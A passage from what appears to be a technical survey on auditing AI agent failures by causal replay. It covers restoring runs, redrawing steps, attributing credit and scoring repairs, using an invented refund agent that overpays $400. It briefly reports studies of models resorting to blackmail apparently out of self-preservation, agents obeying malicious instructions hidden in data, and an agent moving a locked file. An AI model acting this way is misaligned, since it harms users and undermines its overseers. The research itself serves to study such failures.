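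*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a looser comparison. A language model judges whether two customer-service runs had the same net effect, and extra harmless lookups never count as a difference. By that standard, a run that refunds $400 without reading the policy is the same as one that reads it first. This is reasonable for checking the customer's balance, but not for investigating whether the agent follows the rules.

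The argument for strict comparison is that nobody can be sure in advance which differences are harmless. AppWorld accepted or rejected a later request depending on the tokens, even though a token's expiry time looks like a detail one should ignore. Checking only the final grade would also have missed the faults in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots.

Much of this disagreement goes away if the auditor uses different standards before and after the restored point. Up to that point, every action comes from the record and nothing should vary, so a strict comparison is easy and any mismatch needs an explanation. After it, the model makes new choices, and a test for identical text would reject nearly every continuation, so the auditor should compare whatever the claim is about. A replay certificate should also state which level of comparison was used.

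### Choosing a level before looking at the results

The auditor should write down the rule for counting two runs as the same before running anything, because the same replays can give very different results under different rules, as with Sonnet 4's 84% and 26%.

For the refund, the auditor might count a continuation as repeating the original decision if it calls the refund tool for this customer with an amount above $100, whatever the wording. The auditor could separately count how many continuations opened the policy page. The right rule depends on the claim being checked. For code, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency as a Testable Property* that passing the same tests matters more than similar text. To examine what a research agent relied on, *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) compares which documents the agent retrieved, read and cited, because runs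 of equal quality can rest on different evidence.

The rule for matching two runs has to specify which differences are only formatting. A different order of fields in a request usually is, but a different account number changes what the request does. Khatchadourian warns against discarding fields just to raise the agreement score. The choice of fields also limits what a company can investigate later. If its log keeps only tool names, for example, nobody can compare the amounts passed to those tools.

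Missing data needs its own rule. A replay that crashes is neither a match nor a mismatch, and Liu and Lu counted these as unknown. An empty list of tool calls is also ambiguous, since the agent may have used no tools or the recorder may have failed. In Khatchadourian's study, one model had perfect path agreement over 400 runs because it never called a tool.

Even a careful rule may miss some cases. For example, a continuation that pays the customer $99 four times doesn't meet the condition of a refund above $100, although it has nearly the same effect. The auditor should report the result under the original rule, then give the revised count separately and explain the change.

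## How does causal replay find the step that made the difference?

The auditor first decides what counts as a bad outcome, here any refund above $100. The auditor then tests the steps of the refund run one at a time, redrawing each step and counting how often the agent still overpays. These counts are easy to misread because redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, which could also change the outcome.

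### A run as a chain of causes

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how earlier ones produce each later one. At step k the rules are:

aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)

oₖ = the environment's response to aₖ

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ with aₖ and oₖ added

Here π is the agent's policy (the model and its settings), and ~ means the action is a random draw. The final score y is 1 if the agent refunds more than $100 and 0 otherwise.

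An intervention, written do(·), overrides one variable and leaves the other rules alone. Comparing past runs isn't a substitute. If the agent tends to open the policy page only in difficult cases, runs in which it opened the page may overpay more often even though reading it helps. Shah's five interventions answer different questions about the refund:

| Intervention | What changes | Question about the refund |
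|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | A new aₖ from the same policy | Would the agent usually decide this? |
| Force an action | aₖ becomes a $100 refund | What would have followed a smaller offer? |
| Replace a tool result | oₖ becomes the new policy page | Would the new wording have stopped the payment? |
| Edit the history | Part of sₖ | Did an earlier message sway the agent? |
| Change the model | π, from step k onward | Would another model have paid? |

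The same intervention can lead to different outcomes, so one continuation that refunds $100 shows only that this outcome was possible. The auditor needs the probability of a bad outcome given the intervention, P(bad | do), and estimates it from the share of continuations that end badly.

### Redrawing each step of the refund

Suppose the auditor redraws each of the five steps in turn and runs 20 continuations each time. These counts are invented:

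| Step redrawn | Bad outcomes out of 20 | Estimated probability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | 9 | 45% (26–66%) |
| 2. Open the policy page | 8 | 40% (22–61%) |
| 3. Decide on the amount | 7 | 35% (18–57%) |
| 4. Call the refund tool | 20 | 100% (84–100%) |
| 5. Write the confirmation | 20 | 100% (84–100%) |

The recorded run ended badly, so Shah's method measures each step's effect as the fall from 1. Reading the order has an effect of 0.55, which looks large for a step where nothing went wrong. It is this large because a continuation from step 1 also includes a new decision at step 3, and the agent usually decides better the second time. The measured effects of the first two steps both include that improvement.

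Shah therefore picks the last step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the refund run this is step 3. By step 4 the decision to refund $400 is already in the conversation, and the agent carries it out every time.

This rule finds the last step where redrawing the agent's decision could have saved the run, which helps in deciding where to put a check, but it doesn't necessarily find where the run first went wrong. Redrawing also tests only the agent's own choices. If the policy page had given the wrong limit, every continuation that opened the page would have read the same wrong limit, and the auditor would have to replace the tool result to find out whether the error affected the outcome.

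### Comparing with a rerun, not with the recorded outcome

Measuring the fall in the bad-outcome rate from 1 assumes that repeating the recorded action would always end badly. Suppose the test payment system fails one time in five. Redrawing the payment call might then give 16 bad outcomes out of 20, and the latest-step rule would wrongly identify the call as the deciding step. A control continuation that repeats the recorded call exactly would also end badly about 16 times in 20, so redrawing the call has no effect.

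*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) uses this kind of control and also measures how noisy the results are. The study restored an agent's runs at 172 points in simulated household tasks. At each point it ran 16 continuations each of the recorded action and four alternatives, then repeated the whole exercise with new random seeds. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33, which suggests that the sets agreed on a few large effects and much less on the order of the rest. Only three of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. Sixteen or 20 continuations are enough to distinguish 7 bad outcomes from 20, but not to rank steps with smaller effects.

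A fix that works at one step doesn't show that the step mattered more than others. In 30 failed runs, Zhang used scores to choose a step, then picked the best of four alternatives there. With two of the scoring methods, this raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the recorded action. But the gain over the same search at a randomly chosen step was only 3.3 points, which could have been chance.

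In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections to a step, the system re-executes what follows, and the step counts as responsible if any correction turns failure into success. The refund call would count as responsible because changing $400 to $100 fixes the outcome, even though the agent would never have made that change. When the later steps run live, a step can also count as responsible by chance, since only one of several attempts has to succeed. With the invented counts, three harmless rewordings of step 1 would give at least one good outcome 91% of the time (1 − 0.45³). This kind of score is better for finding possible repairs than for assigning responsibility.

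### Where the chance of a good outcome fell

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* avoids the problem with early steps by comparing neighbouring restart points. The value V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history after step t. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Restarting just before a step is the same as redrawing it, so the refund table already contains these values. The chance of a good outcome was 55% before step 1, 60% before step 2, 65% before step 3 and zero after that. The first two steps each raised it by five points, which could easily be chance, step 3 lowered it by 65, and the last two changed nothing. The net loss is 55 points, which equals the chance of a good outcome at the start.

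This measure is more informative than the latest-step rule when a run goes wrong gradually. Suppose the chance of success falls from 60% to 45%, 30%, 15% and finally zero over four steps. Each step lowers the chance by the same 15 points, but the latest-step rule selects only one. With 20 continuations per step it would probably select step 3, and with 100 it would select step 4, so the result would depend on how many continuations the auditor could run. Gradual failures may be common. In 30 of the 47 failed coding runs for which the paper reports these curves, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

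The paper also defines a point of no return, the earliest step after which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%. For the refund this is step 3, because all 20 outcomes were bad, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 12%. A point of no return is easier to establish than the size of a loss, since it doesn't depend on the difference between two noisy estimates.

### Two steps that cause harm only together

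Now suppose the shop adds a review, in which a second model call has to approve each refund. In the recorded run, the agent proposed $400 and the review wrongly approved it. The overpayment would not have happened without both errors. Assume each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, independently of the other.

If the auditor redraws both steps, the outcome is bad with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so their joint effect is 0.91. If the auditor redraws one and holds the other as recorded, the outcome is bad with probability 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. The separate effects add up to 1.4, more than the joint effect, because either step alone could have prevented the payment, and the cases where both would have prevented it are counted twice.

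In ordinary causal replay, redrawing the proposal also redraws the review that follows it. The proposal's effect is therefore 0.91 and the review's is 0.7. The latest-step rule identifies only the review.

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, split the total fairly. Let v(S) be the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in the set S are held as recorded and the rest are redrawn. Here v is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. The auditor holds the steps one after another, notes how much each adds to v, and averages over every possible order:

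| Order of holding | Added by the proposal | Added by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, then review | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Review, then proposal | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The values add up to 0.91, as they should. The first row also gives the losses Δ from the previous method, which assigns more of the blame to the later step because it holds steps only in the order they happened.

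Shah tested the estimator on a small artificial program with this structure and an irrelevant third step. It gave the first two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero, with a total of 0.909. In another artificial program with a decisive middle step, redrawing and the latest-step rule found that step. These results show that the estimators calculate what they are meant to in simple cases with known answers. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, these two programs are the method's only validation, so the tests don't show how well it works on real agent failures.

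With a real agent, holding a later step fixed while redrawing an earlier one can produce nonsense. For example, a recorded approval of a $400 refund doesn't fit a new proposal of $100. The number of possible sets of steps also grows quickly, from 32 for five steps to over a million for 20. Shah therefore samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse. The tool runs new continuations even when the same set comes up again, because reusing the old ones would make the results look more certain than they are.

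*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) also divides credit among a run's actions so that the shares sum to the total. But it estimates what this particular run would have done with its random factors kept the same, which requires more assumptions than redrawing them.

### Changing the history, the environment or both

An agent's mistake can affect later steps through the conversation and through the environment. Suppose the refund agent had wrongly marked the order as returned in the shop's database and mentioned this in a note. An auditor who deletes the note but leaves the database unchanged measures the note's direct effect. If the agent looks up the order again, finds "returned" and still pays, the note had little direct effect, but the mistake may still have caused the payment through the database.

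The total effect includes both routes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that measuring it requires restarting before the mistake or correcting the history and the environment together. They also warn that the agent might never meet a corrected history combined with a damaged environment in practice. The environment can matter a great deal. In ChainSWE, a benchmark they cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when earlier bugs in the same program had been repaired correctly for them, and 36.5% when they inherited the actual results of earlier work.

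Shah uses "direct effect" differently, to mean a step's effect excluding the effect of redrawing later steps. Isolating this direct effect would require using the same random draws in both branches.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four ways to change the history while holding the environment fixed:

| Kind of change | What the agent sees | Example for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Earlier errors corrected | A misread order total is put right |
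| Provenance swap | The same words from a different source | "Exceptions are allowed" moves from the agent's notes to the customer's message |
| Placebo or length-matched history | Harmless or idealized text of the same length | Neutral text replaces a long complaint |
| Counterfactual injection | An error, outdated value or summary that wasn't there | An old $500 limit appears |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) combined healing with injection in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Models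 that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier errors. The task has no environment, so the errors could affect later answers only through the history.

Replacing an agent's history with a different one of the same length helps show whether its behavior depends on what the history contains or only on how long it is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had agents play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that showing them more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. They then replaced real rounds with invented cooperative ones, keeping the prompt the same length. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, with smaller gains in weaker models, so length alone can't explain the decline.

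*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat a wrong claim differently depending on who appears to have made it. The researchers took a false statement from the model's own reasoning and presented it word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In ten of twelve settings, the most effective new label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of this gain may not come from the label, because the new message added an extra copy of the claim that the comparison condition lacked. In one model, setting the copy apart with unlabelled markers accounted for some of the increase. The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so explicitly rejecting the claim more often didn't mean better answers.

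Many harnesses replace older messages with summaries, which are a common kind of injected history. The AppWorld study that rebuilt 590 states, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared live continuations given a summary of the recent history with control continuations given the raw history. The summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 continuations at the first step, and agents repeated more of their earlier calls. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that summaries often caused a little extra work, but severe harm was concentrated at a few points in a run. An auditor whose agent summarizes its history should therefore test those points as well as the agent's actions.

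Some methods edit the history and then keep part of what followed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's earlier replies and replays the rest of the conversation with the user's recorded messages. This shows which replies mattered given those messages, but the user might have answered the changed reply differently.

### Redrawing the agent's reasoning

The refund decision at step 3 may follow several paragraphs of reasoning, and an investigator can redraw that text sentence by sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model on ten difficult maths problems. For each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started with a newly drawn sentence in its place. A new sentence that says the same thing is uninformative, so they kept only those with a sufficiently different meaning.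 They measured importance as the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance = Σ p′(a) · log [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is its probability with a different one. The importance is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the refund agent paid 90% of the time after the original sentence and 40% after a different one, the importance would be 0.75.

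One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed for 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. Accuracy in the continuations fell until sentence 13, where the model planned to convert the number to decimal and check, and then rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed this sentence because the model hadn't yet done the calculation at that point. Across the problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did the arithmetic.

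Redrawing a sentence measures its total effect, including its influence through later sentences. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model from attending to one sentence and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures agreed only weakly (average rank correlation 0.20), partly because they measure different effects.

A removed idea can also come back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept redrawing until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They studied a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently out of self-preservation. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" was easy and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. If the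 refund agent's reasoning includes "This customer has waited long enough", an auditor can't assume that this is why the agent paid the refund.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, while sentences drawn from the model itself, with the same intended meaning, could have a large effect. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit their line of thought. An auditor who wants to see what follows from a $100 decision at step 3 will therefore probably get a better test by redrawing the step until the agent chooses $100 by itself, and continuing from there, than by typing in the decision by hand.

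An agent's decision can take shape over the course of its reasoning. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) examined agents that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. When the researchers kept the first 30% of an agent's reasoning and regenerated the rest, the original outcome recurred in 73% of cases. Keeping 70% raised this to 84%. Two independent runs of the same case would match at least half the time when only two outcomes are possible, so 73% is at most 23 percentage points above chance.

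Keeping the recorded reasoning fixed can also hide the effect of a changed history. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to move files but leave locked ones alone. One small model was never observed moving the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. In a harder variant, the lock changed partway through. There, changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed made a difference in at most two cases to whether the file moved.

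After an auditor swaps in the new policy page, the agent has to reason again from that point. If the auditor keeps the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the old page, the agent will probably issue the same $400 refund, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the page didn't matter. Regenerating individual sentences of the reasoning also requires the full reasoning and a way to continue from the middle of it, which outside auditors of hosted models often lack.

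## How well does causal replay work on real agent failures?

Causal replay takes a lot of computing. Testing every step of a 60-step run with 20 continuations each means starting the agent 1,200 times. An auditor may prefer to read the transcript, or have a model read it, and name the step that went wrong, but readers often name the wrong step. Replay gives better evidence if the auditor also runs control continuations, though even a repair that makes the run succeed may not reveal what caused the failure.

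### Reading the transcript

Transcript reading is usually tested on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run's label marks the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method in 2025 found that step in about 14% of runs.

Newer methods do better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model mapped which steps relied on which earlier ones before choosing the step to blame for the failure, and it chose the labelled step 52.7% of the time. The same model scored 17.9% when it was given the whole transcript and asked for the step directly, although 46.7% of its answers fell within one step of the label. Reading the transcript can therefore narrow the search even when the model misses the exact step.

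The labels are also open to dispute. They mark the decisive step, which is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most methods never run the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that several methods use this definition and then guess the step from the transcript. Human annotators also disagree. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators with shared guidance marked the earliest step worth acting on in 536 failed runs, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them.

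*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, avoids this problem by creating the failures. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the cases where the injection turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known faulty step. Models score much higher on these failures. On 300 of the text-only runs, the simple request scored 69.7% and Deng and colleagues' method scored 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because scores on them are "nearly saturated".

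Those scores probably overstate how well a model would find an ordinary mistake, because injected errors leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Picking the last step with written reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right 58.8% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when later steps also had reasoning.

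Xu and Gao also tested AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural ones that agents made on their own. A simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The injected and natural errors come from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the contrast. Auditors investigate natural failures, so the results on natural errors are the better guide for them, and GPT-4.1 missed almost half of those errors.

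### When the last step is always right

A rule that ignores the content of a run sometimes locates the failure more accurately than every model tested. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on failed customer-service runs from τ-bench. In three groups of runs, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

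This happened because of how they had labelled the failures. In most of them, the agent did nothing harmful but gave up while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer to a human. No earlier step had caused the failure, so by convention they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. One model judge scored 41% on one of these groups, mostly because its instructions didn't explain this convention, and 85% once they did.

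Naagarajan and Streif used a simple form of replay to find the failures that had a decisive step. They took the database as it stood after each change the agent had made, applied the task's known correct actions, and checked whether these still led to the right final state. The decisive step was the first change after which they did not. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, and on failures of this kind the last-step rule did little better than chance. Elsewhere, the share ranged from none of the failures for one agent to 87.4% for another on a related set of telecom tasks.

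This check needs no model calls, so an auditor could start with it if they have a copy of the database and know what the agent should have done. It measures something different from redrawing. For the refund, it would select step 4, because the right balance was still possible until the payment went through, whereas redrawing selected step 3.

The last-step rule does much worse on Who&When but is still a useful baseline. It scores 12.1% on the 58 runs by hand-built teams, higher than the 8.6% scored by the best method in the original study. *AgenTracer* used replay and injected faults to label training data for a small model, which scored 20.7% on those runs. With so few runs, its lead over the rule could be due to chance. On the other 126 runs, the same model scored well above any rule based on position.

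### Reproducing 536 failures

The 536 failures in *Repair or Resample?* came from running three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, on 200 web tasks. The researchers first measured how often each failure happened again under two methods. A plain rerun started the task from scratch. Their replay tool, SymTrace, fed the system the recorded model replies and tool results up to the step the annotators had marked, then let it continue live. Each method had three attempts per failure, and a model judged whether the new run had failed in the same place and in the same way.

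The same failure recurred in 67.97% of plain reruns and 80.78% of replays. Plain reruns reproduced 41.42% of failures in all three attempts, while replay reproduced 52.43%.

Every recorded prefix matched exactly, but most were short, which limited the gain from replay. In 381 of the 536 cases, SymTrace fixed only two or three events, and everything after them could still vary. Replay beat plain reruns by 9.8 points in these cases, by 17.8 points when it fixed four to eight events, and by 25.7 points when it fixed nine or more. An auditor therefore gains most from replaying the prefix when the suspect step comes late in a long run.

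The live part of the run also varied. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but returned a rate-limit error during replay. In another, three replays with identical prefixes produced three different unsupported answers, even though the model ran at temperature zero and made no tool calls between the prefix and the answer. The judge also made mistakes. The researchers checked 72 of its verdicts and found five that were clearly wrong. All five were missed reproductions, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

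The 80.78% figure depends on both how faithfully SymTrace restored the runs and how consistently the agents repeat a failure. Even a perfect restoration would give about the same figure if the agents repeated the failure only four times in five. Separating the two effects requires a replay certificate.

Successful runs were less stable than failed ones. The researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. An agent that succeeds once at a hard task, with or without a fix, may have been lucky.

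### Where the repairs came from

The researchers then tried to repair the 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Resume at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic model | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after the system reviews its failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Plain full rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
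| Resume at a suspicious step, with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

Plain reruns did better than both methods that restarted the whole task with advice. In the best method, SymTrace used fixed rules and a model judge to look for symptoms such as repeated actions without progress or a broken requirement. When the judge rated a step as suspicious enough, SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that point and gave the system an instruction that addressed the symptom. This repaired almost three times as many failures in one attempt as plain reruns did in three.

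The controls, which resumed from a random step or the last step, show that resuming partway through a run isn't enough by itself. But they used a different step from the best method and also gave no targeted instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from the step and how much from the instruction. Giving the same instruction at a random step would have helped to separate the two.

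Some of the accepted repairs also fixed nothing. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the pages the agent read didn't contain the weather records. In a plain rerun, the agent didn't find the records either, but it answered 30% and disclosed that it was relying on general weather patterns. That happened to be correct, so the rerun counted as a success.

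### Scoring a repair against a control

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, builds the control into the score. A model reads a failed run from the simulated shop and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue alone, five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

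causal repair = (successes after the new action ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

in percentage points. If the agent succeeds four times after the new action and once after the original one, the score is +60. The model can't send the agent any advice. The software discards the free-text fields that could carry a plan and shortens the others, so the replacement action has to do the work.

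The control matters because an agent can succeed on a rerun even when nothing is changed. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps and repeated the original action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without a control, those successes would be counted as repairs. The control also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest success rate after its repairs, but it fell to ninth with the control because, at the steps DeepSeek chose, the agent often recovered without a repair.

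Thirteen models tried to repair 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at +32.3. The ranking means little because none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about four pairs would appear to differ by chance alone. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku 5.5 reached +47.4 when Canale and Soulis raised it. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. One action may not be enough to repair a run that contains several independent mistakes.

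These results support choosing carefully which step to change, as the SymTrace experiment did. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to change the last one. Changing the last step still helped in some runs, usually because a single action was missing at the end. SymTrace's last-step control didn't provide this kind of correction, which may be why it repaired almost nothing.

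Agreement among models was a poor predictor of which repairs would work. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models most often chose on 87% of failures, more than any other model, but its repairs ranked eighth. An auditor shouldn't rely on a single diagnosis from one model either. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose all 62 failures a second time, its average score barely changed, but it chose a different step in about a quarter of them.

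For at least one model, finding a repair afterwards is also easier than preventing the failure. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs live, without knowing which would fail, and decide before each irreversible action whether to replace it. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +30.6 live and +45.2 when it could read the finished run and knew it had failed. Three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

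### Failures that don't repeat

ReplayRCA's results apply only to failures that recur. Canale and Soulis started with 124 failed runs and kept those in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts. They then restarted each run before its first irreversible action and dropped it if the agent succeeded in more than one of five continuations. These two filters left half of the 124 runs.

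This selection was necessary because an intervention can show little improvement on a failure that rarely recurs. If the refund agent overpays once in fifty runs, control continuations from the start would succeed 98% of the time, so even a perfect intervention there could raise the success rate by only 2 percentage points. The auditor should then report that the agent sampled a rare bad output, and ask why no other safeguard stopped the payment.

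Such failures may become more typical as agents improve. In 210 attempts with a stronger agent, Canale and Soulis found only three failures that recurred in fresh attempts. After a restart, the agent succeeded in three or four of five continuations of each failure, so they discarded all three. A repair score could seldom measure the stronger agent's failures.

### Does a successful repair reveal the cause?

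In one ReplayRCA task, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The agent's run had 44 steps and included refunds at steps 39 to 42 and an e-mail to the customer at step 43. The automatic checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail. The thirteen models proposed these repairs:

| Number of models | Step | Replacement action | Successes after it | Successes in the control | Score |
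|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 2 | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 2 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 1 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 1 | 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The controls give good evidence that the original e-mail contributed to the failure. The control at step 42 repeated the original refund and let the agent write a new e-mail, and three of five continuations succeeded. The control at step 43 repeated the original e-mail, and only one of five succeeded. These numbers are rough because each control had only five continuations, but they are consistent with the checker's finding.

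Looking up an order at step 34 also scored +60, as much as two of the e-mail repairs. But all the refunds in the recorded run were correct, so the checker could find no fault there. The lookup may have improved the decisions the agent made again after step 34, or it may have had no effect. If three of ten continuations succeed regardless of the action, all three will fall in the group with the new action about one time in twelve. An auditor who saw only this +60 might wrongly conclude that the agent's mistake was failing to look up the order.

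Canale and Soulis say their score measures whether an intervention works, not what originally caused the failure. In their example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can repair the run. They argue that operators mainly care whether a correction works. That is reasonable for someone deciding where to add a safeguard, but it isn't enough for an auditor who has to explain why the agent overpaid, because correcting the amount would work even if the agent had never had access to the policy.

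Other tools that test repairs have the same limitation, and some have weaker controls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compare several of them. DoVer edits a plan or a message at a saved checkpoint and resumes the run. REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and reruns the agent from there. Its control runs included some with the repair at the wrong step, but it ran the repairs at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2, so part of any difference could come from the temperature. CausalFlow replaces a step, then runs the later steps where it can and predicts them where it can't, so some of its results are counterfactual simulations, not causal replays. None of the three reports a measured replay certificate.

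To infer a cause from a successful repair, the auditor needs to know what the agent normally does at the same step. For the refund, the auditor runs three sets of 20 continuations from just before step 3. The first set repeats the $400 decision, the second lets the agent decide again, and the third forces a $100 refund. Suppose every continuation overpays in the first set and none do in the third. The repair works every time, but the auditor needs the second set to interpret that result. If 7 of 20 overpay there, as in the earlier example, the agent usually gets this decision right and the recorded choice was an unlucky draw. If 19 of 20 overpay, the agent would almost always make the same mistake given what it had read. The auditor would then have to look for the cause in the policy page, the agent's instructions or the model itself, and test each by changing it.

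## Can we know what this very run would have done?

The auditor can use continuations to learn how often runs like the refund run go wrong. But the shop's managers may ask whether a clearer prompt would have stopped the $400 payment in the refund run itself. To answer, the auditor has to make an assumption about chance that they can't check.

### A class of runs and a single run

Suppose the agent had a 60% chance of refunding $400 at step 3 and would otherwise have escalated the case. A clearer prompt lowers that chance to 40%. Over 100 similar cases, the new prompt would cut the expected number of refunds from 60 to 40. This is an effect on a class of runs, and the auditor can measure it by sampling enough continuations.

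This refund's probability of going ahead under the new prompt may not have been 40%, because the auditor also knows that the agent paid it under the old prompt. Whatever chance factors led the agent to pay then might have had the same effect under the new prompt.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes a system and produces new runs unrelated to the old one, while a counterfactual is what would have happened in the old run if the change had been made. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault means showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the poor care.

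Pearl's method for answering such a question has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden chance factors from what happened.
2. Action: make the change.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the same chance factors.

### Separating the prompt from the luck

In a language model, the chance factors are the random numbers that pick each token. To hold them fixed while the prompt changes, an investigator has to keep them apart from the probabilities. The noise-adding method that vLLM uses for seeded sampling does this, and Oberst and Sontag proposed the same method for counterfactuals about decision processes in general:

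choice = the option v with the largest log pᵥ + gᵥ

Here pᵥ is the option's probability, and gᵥ is Gumbel noise, calculated as −log(−log uᵥ), where uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each option. With this noise, the formula picks each option with probability exactly pᵥ. Changing the prompt changes pᵥ but not gᵥ.

Two groups applied this to language models in 2024. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, so they can regenerate the original noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a text whose noise nobody saved. For each token in the text, they draw a plausible winning total, draw lower totals for all the other possible tokens, and subtract the log-probabilities to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a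 range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to produce altered versions of students' writing.

### One refund, three answers

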